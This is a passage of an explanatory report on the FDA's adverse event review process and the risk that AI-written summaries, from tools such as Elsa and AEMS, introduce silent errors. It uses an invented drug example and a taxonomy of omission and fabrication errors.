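# AI-written summaries in the FDA's review of adverse event reports: human oversight, auditing and silent errors

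## How an adverse event report becomes a safety decision

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines for sale in the United States and monitors their safety for as long as they stay on the market. Clinical trials cannot reveal every risk of a drug, because far more people take it after approval, and many of them have other illnesses or take other medicines. To find harms that trials missed, the agency relies heavily on adverse event reports. Each report describes harm to one patient that someone suspects a product caused. FDA safety reviewers read the reports, group similar ones and judge whether the drug is a likely cause.

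FDA staff now also have software that can summarize these reports, so a reviewer may first read a patient's history in a machine-written summary. How much a mistake in the summary matters depends on when in the review the summary is used and whether anyone goes back to the original report.

### Who reports harm, and what a report contains

An adverse event report is technically called an individual case safety report (ICSR). In *Best Practices for FDA Staff*, a guide to monitoring medicines after approval, the FDA (2024) describes how its reviewers should handle these reports. The law requires companies that make or distribute medicines to report. Patients, relatives and clinicians report by choice, either to the FDA or to the company, which must forward some of these reports to the FDA. But the law requires health care providers to report some events after vaccination.

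In March 2026 the FDA said it receives about 6 million adverse event reports a year, in seven databases covering drugs, vaccines, medical devices, food, tobacco and animal products. That month it began replacing them with a single platform, the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS). The older database for drugs and biological products, the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS), received more than two million reports in 2025. That is nearly three times the number in 2011, according to *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance* (Lopez, Boccia and Sessa, 2026).

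A report consists of coded fields and a free-text narrative of what happened to the patient. The fields include the patient's age and sex, the drugs with their doses and dates, the reason for treatment, and the outcome. Each drug is listed as a primary suspect, a secondary suspect, or concomitant, meaning the patient was taking it at the same time. The FDA codes the adverse event using terms from the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA), a standard vocabulary that lets software count reports of the same reaction.

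An invented drug, calvoprine, illustrates how the two parts differ. It is a daily migraine tablet that came on the market eighteen months ago, and its label does not mention liver injury. The coded fields of one report list a 58-year-old woman, calvoprine as the primary suspect, acetaminophen as a concomitant drug, the term for acute hepatitis, and a hospital admission. Large amounts of acetaminophen are well known to damage the liver, so judging from these fields, either drug could have caused the hepatitis.

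According to the narrative, she took acetaminophen about twice a month. She became jaundiced five weeks after her first dose of calvoprine, had no history of liver disease and tested negative for viral hepatitis. Her liver enzymes, which rise in the blood when the liver is damaged, returned to normal after her doctor stopped calvoprine. When she restarted it, they rose again within ten days.

Real reports follow much the same pattern. *Trust but Verify* (Ball, Talal and colleagues, 2024), an account by FDA staff and academic partners of their attempts to automate parts of the review, notes that information about timing, other medicines, medical history and alternative explanations is typically in the narrative. Coded fields can hold some of this, such as start dates and the result of stopping or restarting a drug, but they do not connect the facts into a sequence of events. The narrative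 can also help identify the product. People who took a generic drug often report it under the better-known brand name, and the FDA advises reviewers that for biosimilars (close copies of biological medicines), the narrative may contain more information about which product the patient received. The narrative helps only if the sender included these details, and reports vary widely in quality. When a report contains too little detail, reviewers may ask the sender or the company for test results or an autopsy report.

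People outside the FDA have less information than its reviewers. The public FAERS dashboard did not display narratives. Lopez and colleagues drew their cases from the quarterly data files and used a fixed template to generate narratives from the coded fields, so their results apply to tidier text than FDA reviewers have to read.

### Serious and severe

The FDA classifies an adverse event as serious if it results in death, a threat to life, a new or longer hospital stay, persistent or significant disability, or a birth defect. Other important medical events can count if they may endanger the patient and require treatment to prevent one of those outcomes. Seriousness therefore depends on outcome, whereas severity is the intensity of the event. A severe headache that fades by evening is usually not serious, but a moderate infection is serious if it keeps the patient in hospital overnight.

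When reviewers decide which signals to evaluate first, they consider whether the outcome was serious and how severe the event was relative to the disease being treated. For example, a degree of nausea that patients accept from a cancer drug may be too much from a migraine tablet.

### From single reports to a case series

Because calvoprine contains an active ingredient that the FDA had not approved before, a reviewer should generally screen incoming reports every week for the first three years after approval. The reviewer also periodically screens all reports on the drug together, partly with statistical tools that measure disproportionality, an excess of one event among a drug's reports compared with other products in the database. If 4 percent of calvoprine reports mention liver injury, compared with 1 percent of reports on all other drugs, the ratio is 4 and the combination of drug and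 event deserves a closer look. The FDA treats a high ratio as a hypothesis rather than proof that the drug causes the event, and a problem can exist without one.

Suppose the reviewer notices several liver reports in a few weeks. These may amount to a safety signal, which is information suggesting a new, possibly causal link between a product and an event (or a new aspect of a known link) that is likely enough to justify further checking. To investigate, the reviewer first retrieves the relevant reports. A broad search, such as one for every calvoprine report with any liver-related term, finds more true cases than a narrow search but also more irrelevant reports. Suppose the broad search returns 70 reports.

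Some of these reports describe the same patient. The 58-year-old woman might appear in one report from her hospital, another from the manufacturer and a third that she sent to the FDA herself. According to Ball and colleagues, safety reviewers have generally found such duplicates by hand, comparing reports in spreadsheets. Removing them leaves 52 reports.

Next, the team applies the same set of criteria, called a case definition, to every report to decide whether it describes the condition. For calvoprine, the definition might require a liver enzyme level at least five times the upper limit of normal. When a report gives no test values, reviewers may also accept a diagnosis from a qualified health professional, to avoid losing useful reports. Meeting the case definition does not establish what caused the injury. In the example, 34 reports meet it.

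Causality assessment is the judgment of how likely it is that the drug caused the event in a given report. The FDA sorts the evidence under five heads:

- chronology, including what happened when the patient stopped or restarted the drug
- precedents, such as a known effect of a chemically similar product
- biological or pharmacological plausibility, for example a toxic concentration in the blood
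- the quality of the information
- alternative causes, such as other diseases and other medicines

The strongest evidence in the woman's case is the timing. Her injury appeared after she started the drug and faded after she stopped it, which reviewers call a positive dechallenge. It returned on the second exposure, which they call a positive rechallenge. The FDA says one well-documented report of a positive rechallenge can strongly suggest or even establish a causal association. A single sentence in a narrative can therefore outweigh dozens of less detailed reports.

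Reviewers have no settled formula for combining the evidence. The Naranjo scale, which Lopez and colleagues used, has ten scored questions on matters such as timing, alternative causes and objective evidence, and the total rates a case from "doubtful" to "definite". The FDA prescribes no set of categories and notes that no standard method has been validated. Its reviewers rely mainly on expert judgment, and experts differ. In an FDA study that Ball and colleagues describe, three adjudicators rated reports on a five-point scale. Even when the researchers reduced the scale to two groups (certain, probable or possible against unlikely or unassessable), all three agreed on only 61 percent of the reports. Reviewers consider judging whether a drug caused an event the hardest part of their work, which is one reason they have been reluctant to hand it to software. Because careful readers of the full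 report can disagree, a conclusion drawn from a faulty summary may not stand out as wrong.

Suppose the reviewer judges calvoprine a probable or possible cause in 20 of the 34 reports. These 20 become the case series, the set of reports that the agency assesses together. In the review document, the reviewer explains why each report belongs in the series, describes patterns across the cases and discusses the most informative ones in some detail. Human reviewers were therefore summarizing reports long before software could do it.

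### What the counts leave out

Whether 20 cases is many or few depends on how many people took the drug, which the database does not record. The FDA can estimate the number of prescriptions from commercial data and divide the number of reports by that estimate. If pharmacies dispensed 400,000 prescriptions for calvoprine, the reporting ratio is 20 / 400,000, or 5 reports per 100,000 prescriptions. This is not the rate of liver injury among patients, because the numerator leaves out unreported cases and the denominator is an estimate of prescriptions from a different source.

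Drug-safety researchers writing about AEMS in The Scientist in 2026 cite an expert estimate that people report only about 10 percent of adverse events. They also note that press coverage of a product can sharply increase reports and create an apparent signal where there may be none. Because the share of events reported varies, multiplying the number of reports by ten would not reliably give the number of events. The FDA warns users of the AEMS dashboard that it contains many duplicate and incomplete reports, and that a report does not mean the product caused the event.

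These limits make the details of individual cases more valuable, because when the total count is unreliable, much of the argument depends on a few well-described patients.

### From a signal to a decision

For drugs, the case work is part of a formal process whose steps and deadlines are in the FDA's *Collaborative Identification, Evaluation, and Resolution of a Newly Identified Safety Signal (NISS)* (2020), an internal procedure of its Center for Drug Evaluation and Research. The FDA says its center for biological products has a separate but similar process.

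The staff member who spots a signal, or that person's supervisor, becomes its Signal Identifier and opens a file in a central database. The event must generally be serious, but medication errors, signs of a quality defect and signs that a generic does not match the original also qualify. Triage follows, usually within 45 days, and relies on rough evidence such as crude report counts, a first estimate of use and an initial literature search. The Signal Identifier can then close the file, for instance because the label already describes the reaction adequately, and records the reason in two or three sentences. Calvoprine's label does not mention liver injury, so its file stays open.

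A team then evaluates the signal. This phase includes the full review of the database, so most of the retrieval, sorting and assessment of the liver reports would happen here. A Safety Lead coordinates the work and should leave time for a decision within 6 months if the risk could affect public health or the balance of benefit and risk, and within 12 months otherwise. Some delays, such as a wait for data from the manufacturer, can extend the limit by up to 6 months. The team compares the case series with clinical trials, published studies and patterns of use. It may also ask for an analysis in Sentinel, the FDA's network of insurance and health-record databases, which, unlike voluntary reports, can follow defined groups of patients.

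One official, the Signatory Authority, makes the final decision. For a brand-name drug, this is a director or deputy director in the Office of New Drugs. The official classifies calvoprine's liver injury as an identified risk if there is adequate evidence of an association, as refuted if the evidence makes an association unlikely, and as indeterminate if the findings are inconclusive. The Safety Lead makes a recommendation and writes a memorandum summarizing the team's views, unless an existing review already does so. There may thus be a case summary, a review of the series and a memorandum between the woman's narrative and the official's signature.

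If the risk is real, the FDA can require the manufacturer to change the label. For calvoprine, the new label might warn of liver injury and advise testing enzymes before treatment. The agency can also issue a Drug Safety Communication, a public notice that explains the problem and what doctors and patients should do. If labeling is not enough, it can require a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy (REMS), a program that may, for example, require special training for prescribers or monitoring for patients. It can also order further studies and, in the most serious cases, suspend or withdraw approval. If the evidence is insufficient, staff can keep watching for new reports.

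### The quarterly list of potential signals

The public can see some of this work before it ends. Section 921 of the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 directed the FDA to screen its adverse event database every two weeks and to post a quarterly report of any new safety information or potential signal of a serious risk. In 2016 Congress kept the quarterly report but replaced "bi-weekly screening" with "screenings" and required the agency to publish its best practices for surveillance.

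The FDA's current web page, *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks*, covers signals that rest wholly or partly on AEMS data. Each entry names the product and the potential risk, and later the action that the FDA or the manufacturer took. Calvoprine would appear in the quarter in which staff first identified the signal, quite possibly months before the decision. The listing would mean that the FDA was evaluating the signal, not that it had found that calvoprine causes liver injury or was advising patients to stop taking it. The entry stays on the page until the FDA takes action or decides that none is necessary, and then moves to an archive. The FDA's biologics center exempts vaccines from these postings.

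The list shows which risks the FDA is examining, but readers cannot retrace from an entry how reviewers read the reports behind it.

### Where a machine-written summary could enter

A language model is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text to predict which words are likely to come next. It builds a summary of a report from these predictions, and this process does not by itself check each statement against the report.

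A summary of one patient's narrative could be used at the weekly screening, to help a reviewer choose which reports to read in full, or at the causality assessment. For the woman who took calvoprine, a usable summary has to include the five-week interval, the small amount of acetaminophen, the negative virus tests and the results of stopping and restarting the drug. A summary that left out the restart would still seem complete, and a reviewer who relied on it might rate the case "possible" when the full text supports "probable" or better.

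A summary of a case series describes the 20 patients as a group, including their ages, how soon the injury began and how many recovered after stopping the drug. It could enter the review document or the Safety Lead's memorandum. The program has to count and group the cases correctly as well as read them, so "most patients recovered" can be false even if the program interpreted every report correctly. The summary's readers, up to the Signatory Authority, are also likely to be less familiar with the narratives than the reviewer who screened them.

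A reviewer can also ask software a question that requires searching many reports at once, such as how many describe liver injury on calvoprine with no other likely cause. The answer is also a summary, and a reviewer could use it at the periodic screening, at retrieval or during the 45-day triage. The software must select the relevant reports before it writes an answer, and it has a very large number to search. Lakhan (2026), in *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Monitoring*, analysed over 32 million records within weeks of the launch of AEMS. A reviewer can open the reports that an answer cites, but the answer doesn't show which relevant reports the software missed. If the Signal Identifier closes the file because of that answer, nobody will run the full search that might have found them.

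## The AI tools the FDA has put into this work

FDA staff have had a language model that can summarize adverse event reports since June 2025. The agency also runs programs on these reports that don't write summaries. It calls all of these tools AI in its announcements, but their risks differ. When a program that looks for duplicates proposes that two reports describe the same patient, a reviewer can check by comparing them. When a program summarizes a report, a reviewer may read the summary instead of the report.

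### Programs that sort reports and programs that write about them

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes the FDA, publishes an annual inventory of its AI uses. A 2024 entry, *Artificial Intelligence-based Deduplication Algorithm for Classification of Duplicate Reports*, describes software for identifying duplicates, which reviewers have generally found by hand. The software extracts clinical details from the narratives, combines them with the coded fields and estimates how likely two reports are to describe the same patient. Its main purpose is to clean the whole FAERS database for statistical screening. HHS listed it at the stage of "implementation and assessment" and rated it neither rights-impacting nor safety-impacting.

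A program like this can still make harmful errors that nobody notices. If it treated the 58-year-old woman's calvoprine report as a copy of another woman's, her positive rechallenge could drop out of the case series. But its developers can measure how often this happens by testing it on pairs of reports that people have already judged and counting its errors. A summary has no single correct version, so someone has to decide whether the report supports each sentence and then look for omissions.

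Redaction software, which blacks out confidential passages before the FDA releases a document, is also fairly easy to score. At a Food and Drug Law Institute conference in May 2026, FDA officials put the accuracy of AI-assisted redaction at 98 percent for documents requested under the Freedom of Information Act, according to the law firm Skadden's *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting*. Skadden's account doesn't explain how the agency measured this, and the figure doesn't show how well a model summarizes.

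Digitization software turns paper and scanned pages into text, so it can introduce errors before any summary is written. If it read the woman's liver enzyme value of 610 as 61, her report might no longer meet the case definition. A summary could then repeat the wrong number, and a reviewer who compared the summary with the digitized text would find no discrepancy.

At least one project from before Elsa used a language model. HHS's *LLM-Assisted VAERS Analyses*, another 2024 entry, describes an in-house tool that would let reviewers ask their own questions of the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS). FDA staff began work on it in December 2023, and it was still in development when HHS published the entry. HHS gave it the same rating as the duplicate finder, although a reviewer might act directly on its answers. The department's inventory for fiscal 2025 lists about 450 uses, and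 The Pharma Letter's *US health agency ramps up AI use as transparency gaps persist* (2026) notes that most are classed as not high-impact, or as presumed high-impact and later downgraded. An outsider therefore can't conclude from a low rating that a tool only sorts reports.

### Elsa and the six-minute claim

Elsa is the FDA's general assistant for reading, writing and summarizing, and it runs on a large language model. The FDA launched it for all employees on 2 June 2025. The agency listed summarizing adverse events "to support safety profile assessments" as an example of how Elsa can be used.

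The wording doesn't make clear which adverse events the FDA meant. Companies also record adverse events during clinical trials and submit them when they apply for approval, and a reviewer assessing a new drug's safety profile would work largely from those. Lawyers at Skadden write that the FDA is applying AI to data it already holds, "such as adverse event reports", but they don't name the tool or the step of the review where it is used. Some FDA staff probably use Elsa to summarize individual reports from the database, but the agency's launch announcement doesn't establish this.

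*FDA launches agency-wide AI tool 'Elsa' ahead of schedule* (Al-Faruque, 2025) quotes Marty Makary, the FDA commissioner at the launch, as saying in a video that one scientific reviewer had told him "what took him two to three days, now takes six minutes". Assuming eight-hour days, that would make the work 160 to 240 times faster. This is one person's account, and Makary did not name the task or say how long it would take to check the result. If the task involved reading long documents, six minutes would leave almost no time to compare the output with them. Makary also said in the video that staff had told him they liked using Elsa to summarize adverse events, but he did not connect the six minutes to that use.

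Staff had mixed first reactions to Elsa, according to *FDA's Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff* (Al-Faruque, 2025). Two senior officials said it named a former commissioner as the current one because its knowledge ended in April 2024. A reviewer who uploaded test reports and asked Elsa about them had a better experience, finding only two minor mistakes when checking the answers. The reviewer thought Elsa was more accurate when it worked from documents the user supplied. Answering questions about an uploaded document is closer to summarizing an adverse event narrative than naming the commissioner is, but this was one person's informal check on a different kind of document.

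Elsa also displayed a disclaimer saying that it was an aid rather than a "decision maker", that regulatory decisions were reserved for human experts and that users should verify its responses.

### Reports of invented studies

On 23 July 2025 CNN published interviews with six current and former FDA employees, which Gizmodo's *FDA’s New Drug Approval AI Is Generating Fake Studies* describes in detail. Some of the employees had found Elsa useful for meeting notes and summaries, but three said it made up studies, and employees also said it misrepresented real research. When staff tested it with simple questions, such as how many drugs of a certain class the FDA had approved for children, it gave wrong answers in a confident tone. "Anything that you don’t have time to double-check is unreliable," one employee said. According to NBC Palm Springs' *FDA's AI Tool for Drug Approval Faces Accuracy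 Concerns* (2025), which carried CNN's short version of the story, Elsa also had no access to many of the documents reviewers needed.

FDA spokesman William Maloney told Gizmodo that CNN had mischaracterized the agency's information and had relied on "disgruntled former employees" and on people who had never used the current version of Elsa. Gizmodo asked him what exactly was wrong and got no answer. Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies* (2025) reports that Makary told CNN he had not heard those specific concerns and that use of Elsa was voluntary.

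Officials did accept that language models in general hallucinate, meaning that they produce plausible but false statements. Gizmodo attributes the admission that Elsa could "potentially hallucinate" to Makary, while The Decoder's *FDA is using an AI system* attributes it to Jeremy Walsh, the FDA's chief AI officer. In NOTUS's *‘They Have To Figure Out If They Can Trust The Software’*, published the following week, an HHS spokesperson went further, saying that such models "inherently hallucinate" and that the FDA had therefore introduced guardrails, disclaimers and training.

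NOTUS also spoke to an FDA reviewer who had stopped using Elsa to draft letters to drug companies because it invented FDA guidance documents. One was believable enough that colleagues searched for it on the agency's network.

None of the failures Gizmodo, Engadget and NOTUS recount involved a summary of an adverse event report. Most arose when staff asked Elsa for a fact or a reference, which is a different task from summarizing a text the user supplied. The complaint about misrepresented research is the closest to a summarizing error, because it concerns errors about real documents. The accounts also give no error rate, because nobody counted how many answers were right.

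People found these errors by looking for the study or the guidance and not finding it. That kind of search would not reveal that a summary of the calvoprine narrative had left out the restart.

### From Claude to Gemini

The model inside Elsa has changed since those complaints. Law360 reported that Elsa used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 at launch. In late February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. PBS traces the order to a dispute, unrelated to the model's accuracy, in which Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

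HHS cut off its employees' direct access to Claude within days. The change inside Elsa was more gradual. NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic's Claude* quotes a banner on an internal FDA website, which said that Google's Gemini was already available in Elsa and would "become the primary model going forward". Both models remained available for the time being. One FDA employee told NOTUS that the agency had spent a year training reviewers to write prompts. The employee doubted that Gemini could replace Claude for complex study reports. By late May, *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review* (Athni, 2026) described the FDA's shift to Gemini as already made.

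In *FDA's Elsa AI Switches From Claude To Gemini*, Chew and Yang (2026) explain why changing the model can affect accuracy. They describe Elsa as a retrieval-augmented generation system built by the consulting firm Deloitte. When a user asks a question, the software searches a store of documents for relevant passages and puts them into a prepared prompt, and the model writes an answer from them. Deloitte and the FDA had adjusted the search and the prompts to the way Claude behaves, so Chew and Yang argue that the agency would have to rework and revalidate the whole system for Gemini. Chew and Yang advise companies that submit data to the FDA, and they warn of a risk but didn't test either version of Elsa.

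Their reasoning applies to summaries as well. A prompt that reliably led Claude to mention a positive rechallenge might not have the same effect on Gemini. An error rate applies only to the combination of model, prompt and retrieval software it was measured on, and staff who had learned where the old version tended to fail would have to learn this again for the new one. The FDA's 2024 test of machine-written summaries, which the next section describes, came before Elsa, so it cannot show how well either version performs.

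Sources disagree about where Elsa runs. At the launch, the FDA mentioned only a "GovCloud" environment. Axios' *FDA launches agencywide AI tool*, based on details the agency shared beforehand, identified this as Amazon Web Services' government cloud, and Chew and Yang agree. In May 2026, the FDA said Elsa ran on Google Cloud. Athni puts the 2025 version on Google Cloud too, but the Axios account dates from the launch itself. The most likely explanation is that the FDA moved Elsa from Amazon to Google, perhaps when it changed the model. The security certification the FDA cites for the Google environment concerns data protection, so it isn't evidence that a summary is correct.

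### Elsa 4.0 and HALO

On 6 May 2026 the FDA announced Elsa 4.0 and a data platform called HALO (Harmonized AI & Lifecycle Operations for Data). HALO combines more than 40 sources, systems and portals for applications and submissions that the agency's centers had kept separately. The FDA has begun to connect it to Elsa so that staff can query the data without uploading documents to each chat. Elsa 4.0 can also write documents, analyse numbers, draw charts and convert scanned pages to text.

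A reviewer who uploads 20 calvoprine reports has chosen them and knows that there are 20. If Elsa searches for the reports itself, it may find only 17, and its summary of those 17 may be entirely accurate. The reviewer would need a separate count to notice the three missing reports.

The FDA did not say in its announcement whether HALO contains the adverse event database. Athni gives a hypothetical example of a reviewer using it to search reports of harm from medical devices along with past applications. Access may also vary within the agency. Sridhar Mantha, the FDA's acting chief information officer for digital transformation, said that HALO keeps data "compartmentalized and segmented by center" (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA officials discuss new AI tool HALO, other applications of AI*).

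Mantha also told the May conference that staff could trace Elsa's answers to their sources. Skadden reports that the agency uses the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect a language model to databases, and that this keeps an audit trail. The trail could show that Elsa opened the woman's report before it wrote about her, but a reviewer would still have to read the report to check whether Elsa described it correctly.

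Steven Musser, of the FDA's food program, told the conference that AI tools do not judge the quality of scientific evidence. He said a tool might, for example, report that 100 papers found a substance dangerous and three did not, without considering which studies were better. Similarly, a summary of a case series might give a detailed report of a positive rechallenge no more weight than a two-line report. Skadden adds that the outputs can vary from one query to the next. Two reviewers who ask the same question about calvoprine could start from different answers.

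The FDA says in its announcement that human experts "verify all inputs, analytic processes, and output implementation" in Elsa. It does not explain whether an expert compares every summary with every report behind it, which would eliminate much of the time saved, or reads the summary and approves its use, which could easily let omissions through. Conference attendees also heard about REN Bench, an automated system for validating a language model's outputs against the FDA's own datasets. It could in principle produce the missing error rates, but Skadden does not give any results from it or say whether the datasets include adverse event reports.

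### AEMS and its stated AI functions

Elsa is a tool for the whole agency, whereas AEMS holds the adverse event reports. AEMS went live on 11 March 2026. Al-Faruque (2026), in *FDA consolidates adverse events reporting systems*, names six of the seven databases it was to replace. The first three were FAERS, VAERS and the Adverse Event Reporting System (AERS). The FDA planned to add its databases for medical devices, food complaints and tobacco products by the end of May.

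The FDA expects AEMS to save about $120 million over five years. The seven old databases cost about $37 million a year to run, or $185 million over five years, so the savings would be roughly 65 percent. The agency attributes them to the new system's efficiencies and does not say how much, if any, would come from AI.

On its AEMS page, the FDA mentions AI in connection with two functions, redaction and digitization. It also promises "enhanced analytics" and better workflows for processing cases, which may or may not use AI. The launch-day page does not mention machine-written summaries. Peter Pitts, a former FDA associate commissioner now outside the agency, told Al-Faruque that he expected the agency to use AI to scan for potential safety signals and thought it should "take a first putt" at recognizing them.

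Elsa could summarize reports from AEMS even if AEMS has no summarizing function. A reviewer could copy a narrative from AEMS into Elsa, or Elsa could retrieve it if the FDA connects the two systems. The FDA's announcements of the two systems do not describe such a connection.

### Agentic tools and ThinkTrends

The FDA announced on 1 December 2025 that it was giving all employees access to agentic AI, as FedManager's *HHS Launches Sweeping AI Strategy* reported that month. An agentic system uses a language model to plan a task and carry out its steps, often with other software. For example, if it were asked to prepare a case series on calvoprine, it might retrieve the reports, remove duplicates, extract the dates and test values, apply the case definition and write a summary. Elsa 4.0 also lets staff set up custom agents.

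Errors can build up along such a chain. If each of those five steps were correct for 99 percent of reports, and the errors were independent, about 5 reports in 100 would end up with at least one error. The reviewer might see only the final text, where an error can look normal. For example, if the program had mistaken the date of the woman's second exposure for the date of her first, the summary would put the start of her injury at ten days instead of five weeks.

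Deswal (2026) reported in *ThinkTrends’ Agentic AI Goes Live At FDA* on 28 April that an agentic system from the supplier ThinkTrends was processing adverse event reports "at scale". Processing could mean receiving, digitizing or summarizing reports, coding reactions in MedDRA terms, checking for duplicates or ranking reports by urgency. The risk depends heavily on which steps the system performs. A wrong code can distort the statistical screening, while a faulty summary can mislead the person who judges whether the drug caused the harm. The FDA does not mention ThinkTrends on its launch-day AEMS page or in its announcement of Elsa 4.0, so neither source shows which steps the system performs.

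### What is not public

The FDA's announcements of Elsa, AEMS and Elsa 4.0 give no error rate for AI summaries of adverse event reports, cite no validation report and describe no written procedure for checking the summaries. HHS's mention of guardrails and training suggests that such documents may exist inside the agency. Hogan Lovells, a law firm that follows the FDA for companies the agency regulates, said after the release of Elsa 4.0 that it remained unclear how far the tool might invent citations or misrepresent findings.

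The announcements also leave out how many summaries staff produce and whether they use them for weekly screening, causality assessment or the final memorandum. They don't cover whether a review document must identify text that Elsa wrote, or whether the FDA keeps the prompt and model version with it. Without that record, nobody could tell which conclusions relied on a version later found to be faulty.

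More information may come out, but Bilodeau (2026) reported in July, in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, that turnover among the agency's leaders has made the pace of its AI plans uncertain. Under Executive Order 14434, the FDA (2026) has used "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in new public documents since 16 November 2026, so anyone looking for newer documents will need to search for the new term. It refers to the same technologies and does not mean that the agency's tools have become more capable.

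## What a silent error is, and what the FDA's own test found

In 2024, the year before the FDA launched Elsa, a team working for the agency had four small language models summarize adverse event reports and presented the results on a poster. The poster's example is about a man who had an allergic reaction and went to an emergency room. According to a model's summary, the hospital admitted him. The sentence is fluent and medically plausible, so a reviewer who read only the summary would have no reason to doubt it.

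### What makes an error silent

A silent error is one that a reader cannot notice from the summary alone, because the text is still fluent and plausible. The same error can be obvious to a reader who has just read the narrative.

Visible errors are less dangerous than silent ones because the reader can tell that something went wrong and open the report. For example, a summary might give the patient's age as 580, repeat the same sentence three times or date her recovery before her injury.

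Some errors, such as a test value that a hospital mistyped, are in the report before any software reads it. As with a digitization error, comparing the summary with the report would not reveal them. Information missing from the report is also missing from the summary. Slides from FDA's *Natural Language Processing Oct 2025 Webinar* (2025) describe software that extracts patients' ages from reports. After the agency introduced it, 27 percent of reports still had no age because the information wasn't there. A summary of such a report correctly omits the age.

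A summary can also use different words from its source without being wrong. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), a Google study of machine-written news summaries, did not count paraphrases as hallucinations, or anything a reader could infer from the article. By that standard, a summary can fairly replace "jaundice" with "yellowing of the skin and eyes", or describe two dates 36 days apart as "about five weeks" apart. A paraphrase can still lose too much detail. "Liver problems" is a true description of acute hepatitis, but it is too vague for a reviewer to apply the case definition.

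### Six kinds of silent error

Every summary leaves out some of its source, so an omission counts as an error only if the missing fact matters to the decision. A fabrication is a statement that the source contradicts or gives no basis for. An unsupported inference is a plausible guess that the summary presents as if the source had reported it.

Many researchers call both fabrications and unsupported inferences "hallucinations", but they don't all define the word the same way. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a 2026 review, did not combine the results of the studies it collected, partly because of these differing definitions.

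A model can also make errors when it rearranges what is in the report. It can put events in the wrong order, drop a "no" or "not", or attach one patient's facts to another patient. The table gives an invented calvoprine example of each kind.

| Kind of error | In the report | In the summary | Review step it would mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | The patient drank a bottle of vodka a day | Nothing about alcohol | Causality assessment, because a strong alternative cause is missing |
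| Fabrication | No liver test results | "Liver enzymes were eight times the upper limit" | Case definition, because the case now appears to meet it |
| Unsupported inference | He recovered; nothing about whether he kept taking calvoprine | "He recovered after stopping calvoprine" | Causality assessment, because this looks like a positive dechallenge |
| Wrong order of events | She started calvoprine in April and became jaundiced in May | "She was already jaundiced when she started calvoprine" | Weekly screening, because the reviewer may set the report aside |
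| Lost negation | "No history of hepatitis C" | "History of hepatitis C" | Selection of the case series, because the virus could explain the injury |
| Facts moved between patients | A 34-year-old man had a positive rechallenge | A 71-year-old woman had it | The review document, because it would discuss the wrong patient as the most informative case |

Strictly speaking, the last three kinds are fabrications, because the report contradicts the summary. They need separate names because every word in them may come from the report, so a program that looks for terms that aren't in the report could miss them. Models make such errors more often than people do, at least in news summaries. In the test by Maynez and colleagues, between 17 and 20 percent of each model's summaries misrepresented something in the article, compared with 7 percent of journalists' summaries. Newer models still make these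 errors. TechTarget describes an analysis of 100 medical summaries by GPT-4o and Llama 3 in which researchers found hallucinations about the chronology of events.

Silent errors can make a drug look more or less dangerous than it is. *The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings* (Hakim, Painter and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that adds liver failure to a report that doesn't mention it. Reviewers might then pursue a false signal and have less time for real ones. If a model instead dropped the "not" from a statement that a patient did not have hepatitis C, the error could help to hide a real signal.

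Some errors also matter far more than others. In hospital safety, a "never event" is a serious incident that proper safeguards should always prevent. Hakim and colleagues, in work funded by the drug company GSK, apply the term to a wrong drug name and to a misreading of what happened when a patient stopped or restarted a drug. Most errors are probably less harmful. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, a study of 100 emergency visits, found that summaries by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 contained hallucinations and omitted clinically relevant information, but that individual errors had a low potential for harm on average.

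Researchers disagree about whether an unsupported inference is acceptable if it turns out to be true. Maynez and colleagues think a summary may add background knowledge if it is correct and improves the summary. This is reasonable for news, where a reader can look up the year of an election, but no reference work can confirm when a particular patient took her first tablet. If a reviewer treats a guess about her as reported evidence, the case looks better documented than it is, even if the guess is right.

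### Four models and 26 human summaries

Dowdy, Hoffman and colleagues presented the poster *Summarizing FAERS Narratives with Generative AI* at the FDA's 2024 Scientific Computing Days. Five of the seven authors worked for the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton and two for the FDA's Center for Drug Evaluation and Research. They wanted to know whether reviewers could trust AI to summarize adverse event reports, and compared two ways of preparing a model for the work.

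In the first, the team fine-tuned Long T5 Base, a Google model designed for long documents, by training it further on chosen texts. It began by training the model to fill in hidden passages in about a million FAERS narratives from 2021, so that it would learn their vocabulary and style. The team had few pairs of FAERS reports and human summaries, so it taught the model to summarize from research papers instead, using 260,000 scientific articles with their abstracts and 22,000 collections of medical abstracts with matching literature reviews.

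In the second, the team left the models unchanged and gave them a prompt with one example case and its human-written summary. It tried this with three small models: T5 Base, Gemma 2B and Falconsai, a model for medical summarization. One good example usually worked better than either no example or several of uneven quality.

Dowdy and colleagues also point to a technical cause of omissions. Most models of this type can take in only about 400 words at once, and by default the software cuts off the rest. If the calvoprine narrative were 600 words long and ended with the restart, such a model would never receive the most important sentence.

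The team took 26 human-written case summaries, which it called the gold standard, from 11 FDA safety reviews about hypersensitivity (allergic reactions). It used two automatic measures to score how closely the models' summaries resembled the human-written ones.

One measure was ROUGE, which Lin (2004) introduced to judge summaries by counting the words or word sequences they share with summaries written by people. Precision is the share of the machine summary's words that also appear in the human summary, and recall is the share of the human summary's words that appear in the machine summary. The F-measure combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only if both are high.

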